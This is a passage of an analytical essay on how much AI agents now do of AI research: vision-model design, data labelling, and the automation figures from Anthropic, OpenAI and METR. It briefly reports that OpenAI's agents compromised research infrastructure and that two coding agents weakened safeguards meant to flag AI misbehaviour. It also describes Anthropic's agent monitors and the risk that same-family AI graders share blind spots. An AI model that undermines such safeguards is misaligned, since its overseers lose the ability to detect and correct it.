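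Detail can disappear when the software shrinks the picture and again when it merges the patches. Suppose the photo of a receipt is 3,000 pixels on each side and its digits are 30 pixels tall. After shrinking, the digits are nine pixels tall, which is still legible. But each of the 256 tokens has to represent a square 56 pixels wide, which can hold about four lines of print. If the token doesn't preserve whether a digit was a 3 or an 8, the language model can't recover that information through more reasoning.

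*Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) describes two other models that make different compromises. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks pictures further, to 336 pixels across, but keeps a token for each of its 576 patches. InternVL3.5 merges patches in blocks of two by two, and can also split a large picture into parts and encode each part separately. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) says merging does almost no harm, because neighbouring patches are so alike, though this is probably less true of small print than of a blue sky.

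### Easy questions, sixteen times over

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested models on 544 questions that are easy for people, more than half of which include a picture. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the team kept a group only if at least three out of four people had solved the original question. The team also chose questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the exam exaggerates how often models fail at simple things.

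The team tested 18 models on the exam without tools, most of them newer than the questions. The top five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Individual people got 91% of the original questions right and missed the rest mostly through their own mistakes, so the best models were already more accurate than one person working alone.

The models did worse when they had to be right every time. For this measure, a model had to answer all four variants in a group correctly on four tries each, which makes 16 correct answers in a row. The top five averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. If Astra's mistakes had fallen at random, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would have given it only

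$$0.978^{16}\approx 70\%.$$

It did better because it mostly missed the same few questions on every try, which looks more like a missing ability than random error. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always missed, and the rest came from questions it missed only sometimes.

Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). An AI judge sorted the mistakes, and a second judge from another company found nearly the same share for perception. Extra reasoning made little difference to these questions. When Gemini 4 Carbon switched from low to high reasoning effort, its consistency score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. The visual detail may already be lost when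 the reasoning starts, or it may be there but the model hasn't learned to use it.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) is harder still. It tested eight models on 2,876 visual questions that people can solve, and the best model scored 65.6%, even with three tries per question.

These results make vision a good test of how far progress depends on people. Models have become better at mathematics and code partly by reasoning for longer and by practising on problems whose answers can be checked automatically, and AI systems can now do much of the work of setting up that practice. If longer reasoning doesn't help with vision, somebody has to design a better encoder or supply better training data. The weakness is still shrinking quickly. On the exam's vision questions, consistency rose from 73.9% for GPT-6 Astra to 90.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. We can't tell from these scores what OpenAI changed or how much of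 the work its own models did, so published research is better evidence of who makes such gains.

### A search inside a space that people drew

Machines were designing vision models well before language models could write useful code. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) used a small neural network to propose building blocks, called cells, for a larger one. The system built a model from each proposed cell, trained it on small images and used its accuracy as the reward for the proposing network. The search ran on 500 chips for four days. A large model built from the best cell, NASNet, scored 82.7% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. That was about 1.2 percentage points better than the best published human design, with 28% less computation.

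People had fixed the overall layout in advance. They had also chosen 13 operations that the cells could use, picking ones that were common in earlier human designs. Each cell had five steps. At step $b$, the search chose two inputs out of $b+1$, an operation for each input, and one of two ways to combine the results. The number of possible cells was therefore

$$\prod_{b=1}^{5}\left[(b+1)^2\times13^2\times2\right]\approx2.3\times10^{18},$$

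counting some equivalent cells more than once. The model needed two kinds of cell, so the full number of combinations was the square of this.

The search space was huge, but people had filled it with good options. When Zoph and colleagues picked cells at random instead of training a network to propose them, the results were only slightly worse. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that most popular search spaces closely followed the best handmade designs. A larger space with fewer human choices might contain something new, but it takes longer to search. In *EfficientNet* (2019), a search found a small base model, and the researchers then used their own scaling rule to enlarge it into seven bigger ones. Searching at the larger sizes would have taken too much computation.

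The vision transformer overtook these models. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut pictures into patches and fed them to a standard Transformer, the design that had already taken over language processing. After pretraining on a lot of data, the vision transformer did very well against the best convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighbourhoods of pixels, and it took substantially less computing to train. Most models that combine pictures and text now use one as their encoder. NASNet's search covered quintillions of possible cells, but it could never have found this design, however much computing it used. All 13 of its operations were convolutions, ways of pooling nearby values, or plain copying, and none was attention, the central operation in a Transformer.

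A modern agent can write any code, so it isn't confined to a list of 13 operations. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes one agent that worked for about ten weeks on an unusual vision transformer, whose attention compares feature channels instead of image patches. The agent proposed roughly a hundred changes, tested them one at a time and kept those that raised the score.

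An AI agent raised accuracy on a small set of pictures from 69.7% to 96.6%. About 80% of that gain came from its first change, which added a component that ordinary Transformers already have. Progress later stalled, and only six of 29 experiments helped, all by small amounts. The researchers then gave the agent access to published papers and encouraged it to change the model's code as well as its settings. The share of proposals that changed code rose from 5% to 76%, and accuracy began to rise slowly again. On ImageNet, 18 proposals raised accuracy only from 77.65% to 77.91%, still short of the best existing designs. During this phase the agent repeatedly wrote that it should try a fundamentally different kind of operation, but then proposed another small variation on the last one.

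The people involved never chose an individual experiment, but they suggested five directions for the ImageNet phase, and the agent tried versions of all five. Their rule of discarding any change that didn't help immediately may also have caused some of the agent's caution, because it ruled out ideas that need two or three steps before they help. This was also a single run by one agent. Still, the agent was much better at selecting and adapting known ideas than at producing a rival to the vision transformer, much like the post-training agents that kept tuning their first strategy.

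### Who outlines the objects?

Better data has mattered as much as better architectures, and the work of producing it has moved from people to models. This shift is best documented in Meta's work on segmentation, the task of marking exactly which pixels belong to an object to produce an outline called a mask. Few masks exist on the web, so Meta had to make them.

In *Segment Anything*, Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023) started with professional annotators, who clicked on objects while an early version of the model drew the masks. The team retrained the model on the results six times, and the average time per mask fell from 34 to 14 seconds. Next, the model marked the obvious objects and the annotators added the ones it had missed. Finally, the team placed a grid of 1,024 points on each of 11 million pictures, and the model produced masks for whatever lay under each point, without annotators.

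*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), a later model in the same series, is designed to find every object that matches a phrase such as "yellow school bus". The team divided the labelling into proposing masks, checking them and correcting them. Models made the proposals from the start. People did all the checking at first, and the team then used those human decisions to train versions of Meta's Llama model to do it. People continued to correct the difficult cases.

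| Stage | Division of work | New labels | Share of the project's image labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, first | People click, the model draws | 4.3 million masks | 0.4% |
| 2023, second | The model marks obvious objects, people add others | 5.9 million masks | 0.5% |
| 2023, third | The model works alone | 1.1 billion masks | 99.1% |
| 2025, first | Models propose, people check and correct | 4.3 million picture–phrase pairs | 3% |
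| 2025, second | Models propose and do much of the checking, people correct | 122 million pairs | 84% |
| 2025, third | The same, with new kinds of picture | 19.5 million pairs | 13% |

To check the quality of the automatic masks, Mintun and colleagues asked professionals to correct about 50,000 of them. In 94% of cases, the overlap between the original and corrected masks was more than 90% of their combined area. Earlier studies found 85% to 91% agreement between two human annotators on the same measure. The professionals started from the model's masks, so this comparison probably overstates the masks' quality, but training on automatic masks alone also worked nearly as well as training on all the masks.

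The 2025 project measured how much human time the models saved on pictures of food, a subject its models hadn't trained on. Marking everything by hand took an average of 90 seconds for each pairing of a picture and a phrase. Splitting the job into proposing, checking and correcting cut this to 50 seconds when people did all the checks, and to 23 with AI checkers. When the phrase matched nothing in the picture, the average fell from 71 seconds by hand to 6, but when it matched something, the average fell only from 236 to 152, because a person still had to fix the outlines. Only about one in nine phrases matched something, but these took about three-quarters of the remaining time.

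Carion and colleagues also built a dataset of 1.4 billion masks without human labelling. In the food experiment, training data checked by AI was slightly less useful at first than data checked and corrected by people, but it caught up as the amount grew. This worked only when the team mixed in its general high-quality data, which people had helped to make. Using the AI checkers to screen the finished model's answers raised its score on the project's main test from 54.0 to 62.3, compared with 72.8 for people. Human examples remain useful for unfamiliar subjects. SAM 3 performs poorly on aircraft types, medical terms and thermal images, although a small number of human labels is often enough to adapt it.

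### Training without labels, and looking twice

A model can also learn to see without labels, through self-supervised training, in which software creates the training task from the picture itself. The encoder in *Segment Anything* had first learned to fill in patches that the software had hidden. Meta's DINOv3, released in 2025, learned from about 1.7 billion unlabelled pictures. One copy of the network receives a small piece of a picture and learns to match a second copy's output for a larger view. To do this well, it has to learn that a paw goes with the dog around it. The second copy is a running average of the first, so the network in effect produces its own training targets.

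This removes the need for labellers, though people still design the training task and choose the pictures. It also doesn't teach a model what things are called, and captions still helped on a task that involves words. Carion and colleagues compared DINOv2, the previous version, with an encoder trained on 5.4 billion pictures paired with text. When both used the same separate text encoder, DINOv2 scored 35.3 and the encoder trained with text scored 38.1. The encoder trained with text scored 43.2 when it used its own matching text encoder.

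Models have also learned to look at a picture more than once. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, could write code to crop, rotate and enlarge parts of a picture while it reasoned. This avoids much of the loss of detail from shrinking. If the plumber's agent crops the receipt to a third of its width and height, the piece is 1,000 pixels across, and digits that would have been nine pixels tall in Gemma's encoder are now 27. OpenAI gave o3 the tools, but the model chooses where to look. Kelly and colleagues didn't allow tools, so their results may understate what models can do in practice. Zooming would probably help more with small print than with keys on a ring, where some keys hide others.

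### Agents that build vision models alone

The best evidence that agents can improve computer vision unaided comes from satellite and aerial imagery. In *The Last Remote Sensing Model Built by Humans?*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten tasks, including mapping land cover, estimating tree height and steering a drone from written directions. Each agent had 12 hours, one to four high-end chips, training data, pretrained models where suitable ones existed, and a deliberately simple starting program, but no internet access or human help. It could submit its model to a sealed scoring program any number of times, but got back only a score. A separate hidden test graded the final version.

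Models built by GPT-6 Astra beat the best published result on all ten tasks, in fields where researchers had published more than 1,000 methods. The lead varied a lot. The average error in tree height fell only from 2.52 to 2.44 metres, while a drone's success rate rose from 37.8% to 62.4%. People succeeded 87.9% of the time on the drone task. On one task, GPT-6 Astra couldn't train anything and had to find a better way to use a fixed model to answer questions about pictures up to 27,328 pixels wide. The fixed model scored 56.9% by itself, 61.0% with the best published method of directing its focus, and 65.7% with GPT-6 Astra's method.

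The agents made sensible choices for each job. They kept a pretrained encoder for land cover but trained a model from scratch to forecast rain from radar. One agent noticed that the software was reading the infrared part of a satellite picture as transparency. Another traced misplaced ship outlines to a half-pixel error in its own code. On a version of the land-cover job with only six labelled pictures, the agent had each model label more pictures to train the next one. Its score on the sealed program rose from 53.0 to 61.9 over eight rounds, and by the last round the agent had written scripts that ran the whole loop.

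Some of the agent's lead over published work came from better starting materials. On land cover, the agent scored 71.6, up from the previous record of 67.5. A published training recipe reached 70.1 when the researchers gave it a modern encoder and the same time and chips as the agent, so the agent's own decisions probably accounted for about 1.5 of the 4.1 points. The agent still beat a strong human method, with at most $191 spent on model use.

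The agents depended heavily on the score that people had set up. In three runs with a weaker agent on the six-picture job, the final models averaged 59.0. The average fell to 37.4 when the agent had no scores to guide it, whereas forbidding it to train models on earlier models' output lowered the average by only 5.3 points. Zhao and colleagues expect people to keep designing the tasks and scores while agents build the models. Their agents also had an easier assignment than the one in the ten-week experiment, since they could combine whatever known methods worked and didn't have to make an unfamiliar architecture competitive.

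There is much less public evidence about general models such as Gemini or GPT-6. Agents have chosen better fine-tuning data for a model that handles pictures, and the model in *Spatial-Zero* improved by training on visual exercises it generated, but neither project redesigned the image encoder. Laboratories publish little about how they build their encoders, so agents may already be doing more of this work than is publicly known. Agents should be able to score new encoders at least on counting, because a program that draws a table of mugs can record exactly how many are steaming. The need for computing power may be a bigger obstacle, because a new encoder has to work with the language model it is connected to, and testing the two together at full size takes far more computing than these experiments used.

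## How much of the research do AI systems now do at the leading laboratories?

Agents can now post-train a small model, or build a record-setting vision model for satellite images, without help. These results come from experiments, which can't show what share of the daily work at a leading laboratory is done by agents. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish figures on that share from their own records.

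### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes measuring how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and where the computing power goes. Anthropic calls the first measurement its R&D Automation Index. It uses the 0-to-5 scale on which Epoch AI rated research tasks, with the levels labelled AL0 to AL5.

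As AI does more of a task, its role changes from assisting to collaborating to leading. At the leading level, called AL4, AI does most of the task from a high-level request and people only supervise.

Suppose the pipeline that feeds documents into a training run breaks overnight. If AI only assists, an engineer looks for the fault and asks Claude what an error message means. If the two collaborate, Claude does much of the searching and writes the fix, while the engineer decides where to look and which fix to use. At AL4, the engineer tells Claude that the pipeline is broken. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, fixes the code, reruns the failed jobs and reports back, and the engineer checks the result. At AL5, Claude would do all of this without anyone having to ask for it or check the result.

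IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index, describes how Anthropic sampled its staff's work from July 2026 to find out how common each level is. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from work logs, Slack messages and other documents, then sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude then assigned the level, and Anthropic checked the ratings against employees' own judgements.

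In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. It collaborated with a person on roughly another two-thirds, bringing the total it led or shared to more than 90%. Anthropic found no part of the work that Claude did fully autonomously.

The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months may be less abrupt than it looks. A task counts only once it reaches AL4, so steady improvement can produce a sudden rise in the index when many tasks approach that level together. If the degree of automation across tasks followed a bell curve, the average task would have been 2.33 standard deviations below AL4 when the share was 1%, and 0.64 below when it was 26%. Another move of the same size, about 1.7 standard deviations, would bring the share to 85%. Real tasks may not follow a bell curve, however, and the last ones are probably the hardest to automate.

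The index can also rise without people doing any less. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, so without Claude, nobody would have done it. If a laboratory's people still led all 100 of their old tasks and its agents led 35 new ones, AI would lead 26% of the work.

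Even a laboratory with every task at AL4 would stop fairly soon if its people left, because someone still has to make each request. But software already does most of the supervision. According to IT之家, Anthropic's real-time monitor covered more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. Other software checks finished work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and passes the 50 or so most urgent to human reviewers. Engineers also check the work of agents they started themselves, but it is hard to measure how carefully they do this.

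### Who writes the code?

Anthropic reported in June that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged, or accepted into its shared codebase. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

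The share of code that AI systems write can overstate how much of the research they do. Toner and colleagues mention observers who see AI tools as a mundane improvement, comparable to the move from machine code to modern programming languages. Compilers, which translate those languages into machine code, have written nearly all the world's machine code for decades, and software companies still depended on programmers.

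Unlike a compiler, Claude often doesn't need exact instructions. In one case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally have taken two to three days. On open-ended problems like this one, Claude's success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, counting only those where the agent clearly succeeded without needing correction.

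Claude also reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code before the company merges it. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website. Good engineers had missed those bugs. Because the reviewer would have missed the rest, it seems better suited to adding to existing checks than to replacing them.

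### From three times faster to fifty-two

Success rates on real work are hard to compare over time because the work keeps changing. Anthropic also gives each new Claude model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can. A faster version counts only if tests show that it still works correctly. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again.

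In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made a piece of training code run about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

This is strong evidence that Claude can optimise code towards a fixed goal better than a person can in a working day. It doesn't show that Claude could make Anthropic's real training runs 52 times as fast. The starting code must be quite wasteful if one person can quadruple its speed in a day, and engineers have presumably removed most of the easy waste from code that costs millions of dollars to run.

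In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, publicly released a small program called autoresearch, which gives some idea of what happens when the starting code is already good. An AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes on one chip, and keeps the change if the model gets better at predicting text it hasn't seen. The agent can run about 12 trials an hour, or a hundred overnight. The person's only regular contribution is a page of instructions in plain English.

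Karpathy left the agent running for about two days on training code that he had already tuned by hand. It tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. These also helped on a larger model, and together they cut the time to train a model as good as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by about 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. That improvement is much smaller than a factor of 52, but in some ways more impressive, because an expert had already tuned the code. Karpathy chose the goal and wrote the scoring rule, much as people did in the post-training experiments.

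### OpenAI's research intern

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI announced that it wanted an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that the company had reached this goal. Such an intern does research tasks that a person defines and directs, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, also working under human supervision.

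Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose the model GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks (*Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors*). An intern may be the wrong comparison, because interns learn on the job and some go on to set the direction of research.

By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation, about as much as if each person kept one agent running around the clock. Before June, the agents ran for less time in total than people worked. Running time measures how heavily researchers use agents but not how much the agents achieve, since a slow agent takes more hours than a fast one to do the same work.

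OpenAI sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's categories of research work. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. (Planning also takes fewer words than programming, so the share of text probably understates its importance.)

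Some of the best evidence in the report is that OpenAI researchers now ask each other for help less often. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer requests in a main internal support channel, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where they took those requests instead. None of this evidence relies on a model's assessment of another model's work.

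The success rates are less flattering. In the six months before the September report, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's November report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), looks at how often agents finish a task with no human intervention at all. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimates:

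| Time a person would need | Finished without help, March 2026 | Finished without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. They still failed or needed help on about two-thirds of the longer tasks.

Agents' success depends at least as much on the kind of task as on its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% when writing code for inference and serving, which runs a finished model for its users. Serving code is probably much harder because it has to be correct and extremely fast inside a large system, while monitoring mostly requires recognising trouble. OpenAI's researchers also complained about poor code and poor analysis from their agents. Udinmwen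 (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes the company as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Taken at face value, these answers mean the agents are well short of Cotra's parity, the point at which losing the AI would hurt more than losing all the people. But the researchers were guessing about a hypothetical choice, and most people would first imagine losing the colleagues they would miss least.

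People at OpenAI still choose the research priorities, decide which results to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. In July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Keeping this authority takes some effort. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI.

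### Can the companies mark their own work?

Both companies measure their own progress, and neither is neutral. OpenAI set a public deadline for building an AI research intern, defined the term itself, and then judged that it had met the deadline. Anthropic sells Claude, so it benefits if people believe Claude does a lot of difficult work. It has also called for slower AI development, and a high automation figure supports that case.

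Both also use models as graders. Claude rates how much of the work Claude did, and at OpenAI an AI classifier decides whether a task succeeded. A grader from the same family as the model that did the work could easily miss the same mistakes, such as an analysis that is well written but wrong. Comparing some of the ratings with employees' judgements helps, although the employees may not have noticed the mistakes either. OpenAI sensibly left tasks with uncertain outcomes out of its September figures, but this probably removed a lot of the work in which success is a matter of judgement.

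A harder problem is that researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and the overall success rate depends on that mix. Agents are much better at monitoring than at writing serving code. If a team gives its agents equal amounts of each, OpenAI's figures imply a success rate of 52%. If the team then shifts toward what agents do well and makes four-fifths of the tasks monitoring, the rate rises to 68% with exactly the same agents. Conversely, as agents get better, researchers may give them harder tasks, and the success rate then understates the improvement. OpenAI warns that its comparison between March and October doesn't separate changes in the tasks delegated from changes in ability.

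Anthropic's index avoids part of this problem because it samples all research tasks, not only those that people gave to Claude. But it provides little information about how well the work turned out. OpenAI's success rates provide more, so the two companies' figures are more useful together, even though they describe different laboratories. Neither shows how much AI's work speeds up progress.

### An outside check

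METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests public models on its own tasks. It has people do the same tasks and measures difficulty by how long they take. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated these tests on 20 November, adding more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people much longer than the old ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

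One of the new tasks was to design an evaluation of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The evaluation result matters more here because designing evaluations is an ordinary part of AI research. People chose the tests in nearly all the experiments where agents curated data, post-trained models or rewrote their own scaffolding, and agents can't take over that role if they can't yet write a good test.

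The judgement of what is useful is still METR's alone, and its staff know the field well enough to have high standards. It would help to know how many proposals from human researchers they would have accepted under the same conditions. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the move to more creative tests and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on broad access to the company's private data. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), METR concluded that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had been advancing about twice as fast as in the previous year. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to state its highest-level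 conclusions, so this is better than having only the company's word, but outsiders can't check the reasoning.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Twelve minutes or twenty-seven hours?

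Google has also started to publish data of this kind, in the model card (the technical description) for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares Google's and OpenAI's data with an extrapolation of METR's tests. He estimates that the best models at the start of September would have had a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success on tasks like METR's. This is 133 times the horizon he finds for real work at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one for Google (about 9 minutes).

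On these numbers, an agent that should be able to do three days' work can't reliably do fifteen minutes' work. This is partly because benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and a definite answer, and real requests often have neither. A researcher may ask for something impossible, or leave out a fact that everyone on the team knows. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. So even a modest number of impossible requests can make the horizon at 80% success very short.

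The 80% threshold also makes the agents look less capable than OpenAI's own table does. In October, OpenAI's agents finished nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help, which would put their time horizon at 50% success around two hours. Such agents are unreliable even on short tasks, but they fairly often complete long ones. That is good enough when a researcher can quickly tell whether the result is right, but much less useful when checking it takes as long as doing the work.

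Naam may well be right that benchmarks overstate what agents can do in a real laboratory. His comparison is less informative about Anthropic, which he criticises for not releasing data as detailed as OpenAI's. Google's figures suggest that its agents are about as reliable as OpenAI's on its own researchers' tasks, but the companies' tasks and graders may differ too much for a close comparison.

Chinese laboratories don't appear to have published anything similar. DeepSeek's models were already writing the instructions for most of its agent-training tasks in 2025, but it is unclear how much of the coding, debugging and planning at DeepSeek or Alibaba is now done by agents.

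## How much faster is progress because of AI?

Claude leads about 26% of Anthropic's research work, but we can't work out from this figure alone how much faster the research goes. If those tasks once took 26% of everyone's time and now take none, people can spend all their time on the remaining work and finish everything about 1.35 times as fast. If most of those tasks are ones nobody would have done by hand, the gain could be close to zero.

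The parts of a project that AI doesn't speed up also limit how much faster the whole project can go. If coding takes half the time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project can go at most twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. But researchers who could get code instantly would switch to projects that need more of it, and the benefit would then depend on how valuable those projects are.

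Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes several meanings of the claim that AI makes a company's staff four times as productive. Researcher uplift is 4 if having AI is as valuable to the company as having the same staff do everything four times as fast without it, including meetings and thinking. Hiring four times as many people would help much less than that speedup, because they would have to coordinate and many steps have to wait for earlier ones. Asking how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI gives a different measure, since people now do some of that work only because it takes little effort with AI. Uplift multiplies what people do, so even a very high value wouldn't show that research could go on without them.

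### What eight times the code is worth

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out researcher uplift from Anthropic's report that its engineers were producing eight times as much code as in earlier years. His simplest model treats research output $Y$ as a product of code, $q_c$, and everything else a researcher does, $q_o$, such as reading, planning and discussing results:

$$Y=q_c^{\beta}\,q_o^{1-\beta}$$

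Here $\beta$ is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. If code output rises by a factor $M$ and nothing else changes, researcher uplift is

$$U=M^{\beta}=8^{0.5}\approx2.83.$$

Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function, and it assumes a particular answer to the question of how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. The two might instead be like left and right shoes, where more of one is useless without more of the other, or like butter and margarine, where either will do. Kwa tried a range of possibilities between these extremes, and the result barely moved:

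| How easily code replaces other work (elasticity of substitution) | Implied speed-up in writing code | Implied share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (0.5) | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| As in the simple model (1.0) | 8.0 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| Easily (2.0) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift their time to that other work as coding gets faster. Producing eight times the code would then require an enormous speed-up in coding, which would also leave them a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time on it, and a smaller speed-up is enough. The two effects cancel almost exactly when code output has risen by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, which is close to eight.

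The weaker assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI may write longer code for the same job. In an early-2025 METR trial, developers wrote 1.83 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they couldn't, with a 95% interval of 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per person by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase, which reduces the uplift to about 2.1. Kwa calls the 1.83 "sketchy" because it comes from ten developers and much older models. He also notes that Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and then eight times. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that rise, so longer code probably explains little of it.

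AI may also help more with unimportant code than important code. When Kwa allows for this, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66, or between 1.84 and 2.08 if the code is also wordier. Some of the new code may hardly matter. For example, METR staff have redone a project's entire statistical method just to check one result, which they would never have done by hand. Kwa's model also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, but some may be writing more code because it has become fun.

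Correcting other errors would raise the estimate. The model leaves out AI's help with reading, planning and writing, and if AI made all of that work 1.3 times as fast, the simple version would give 3.2 instead of 2.83. Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5 from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and he notes that Claude has checked the mathematics but no other person has.

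A commenter on Kwa's LessWrong note raised a different objection, arguing that faster coding lets people test more product ideas but that they find good ones about as often as before. This may well be true of products, but it seems less true of model training, where people often find good variants by trying more of them. Karpathy's agent, for example, found about 20 useful changes among 700.

### Asking the researchers

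Laboratories can also ask their staff how much AI helps. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on Slack about Claude Mythos Preview, and the median answer was that it quadrupled their output. Redwood Research complains that Anthropic published almost nothing about the question, how long people thought about it, or how much the company believed the answer. Redwood's own low-confidence guess was a researcher uplift of about 1.55x. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay published shortly before the Mythos announcement, gave a figure of about 1.6x for research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 1.4x at the start of the year.

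Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between speed and value. Suppose a researcher spends 36 hours of her week on her usual work and four hours having AI build a dashboard that would have taken her 84 hours by hand. Without AI, the same work would have taken 120 hours, so she can truthfully report a threefold speed-up. But if the dashboard is worth no more to the project than four hours of her usual work, AI has not made her week's work more valuable.

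Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased the speed and value of their work. The median answer for speed was a threefold increase, while the median answers to three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Two of the value questions should have drawn similar answers but didn't, which suggests that people have no firm number in mind. On one measure, the median respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later, and expected that to reach 2.5 in March 2027.

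Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample wasn't representative. METR also examined seven people who gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew about its earlier research on people overrating AI's help.

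That research was the early-2025 trial that also provided Kwa's figure for wordiness. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks, and METR decided at random which ones they could use AI for. They took about 20% longer with AI, according to METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown is out of date, since the tools were far weaker then and the developers had little practice with them. But the gap between the speedup they believed in and the slowdown METR measured is still a good reason to be careful with surveys. It isn't clear how to correct for this gap. The developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, and dividing by that would turn a reported uplift of 4 into 2.7. If the error instead stays at about 40 percentage points whatever the uplift,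 4 would become 3.6.

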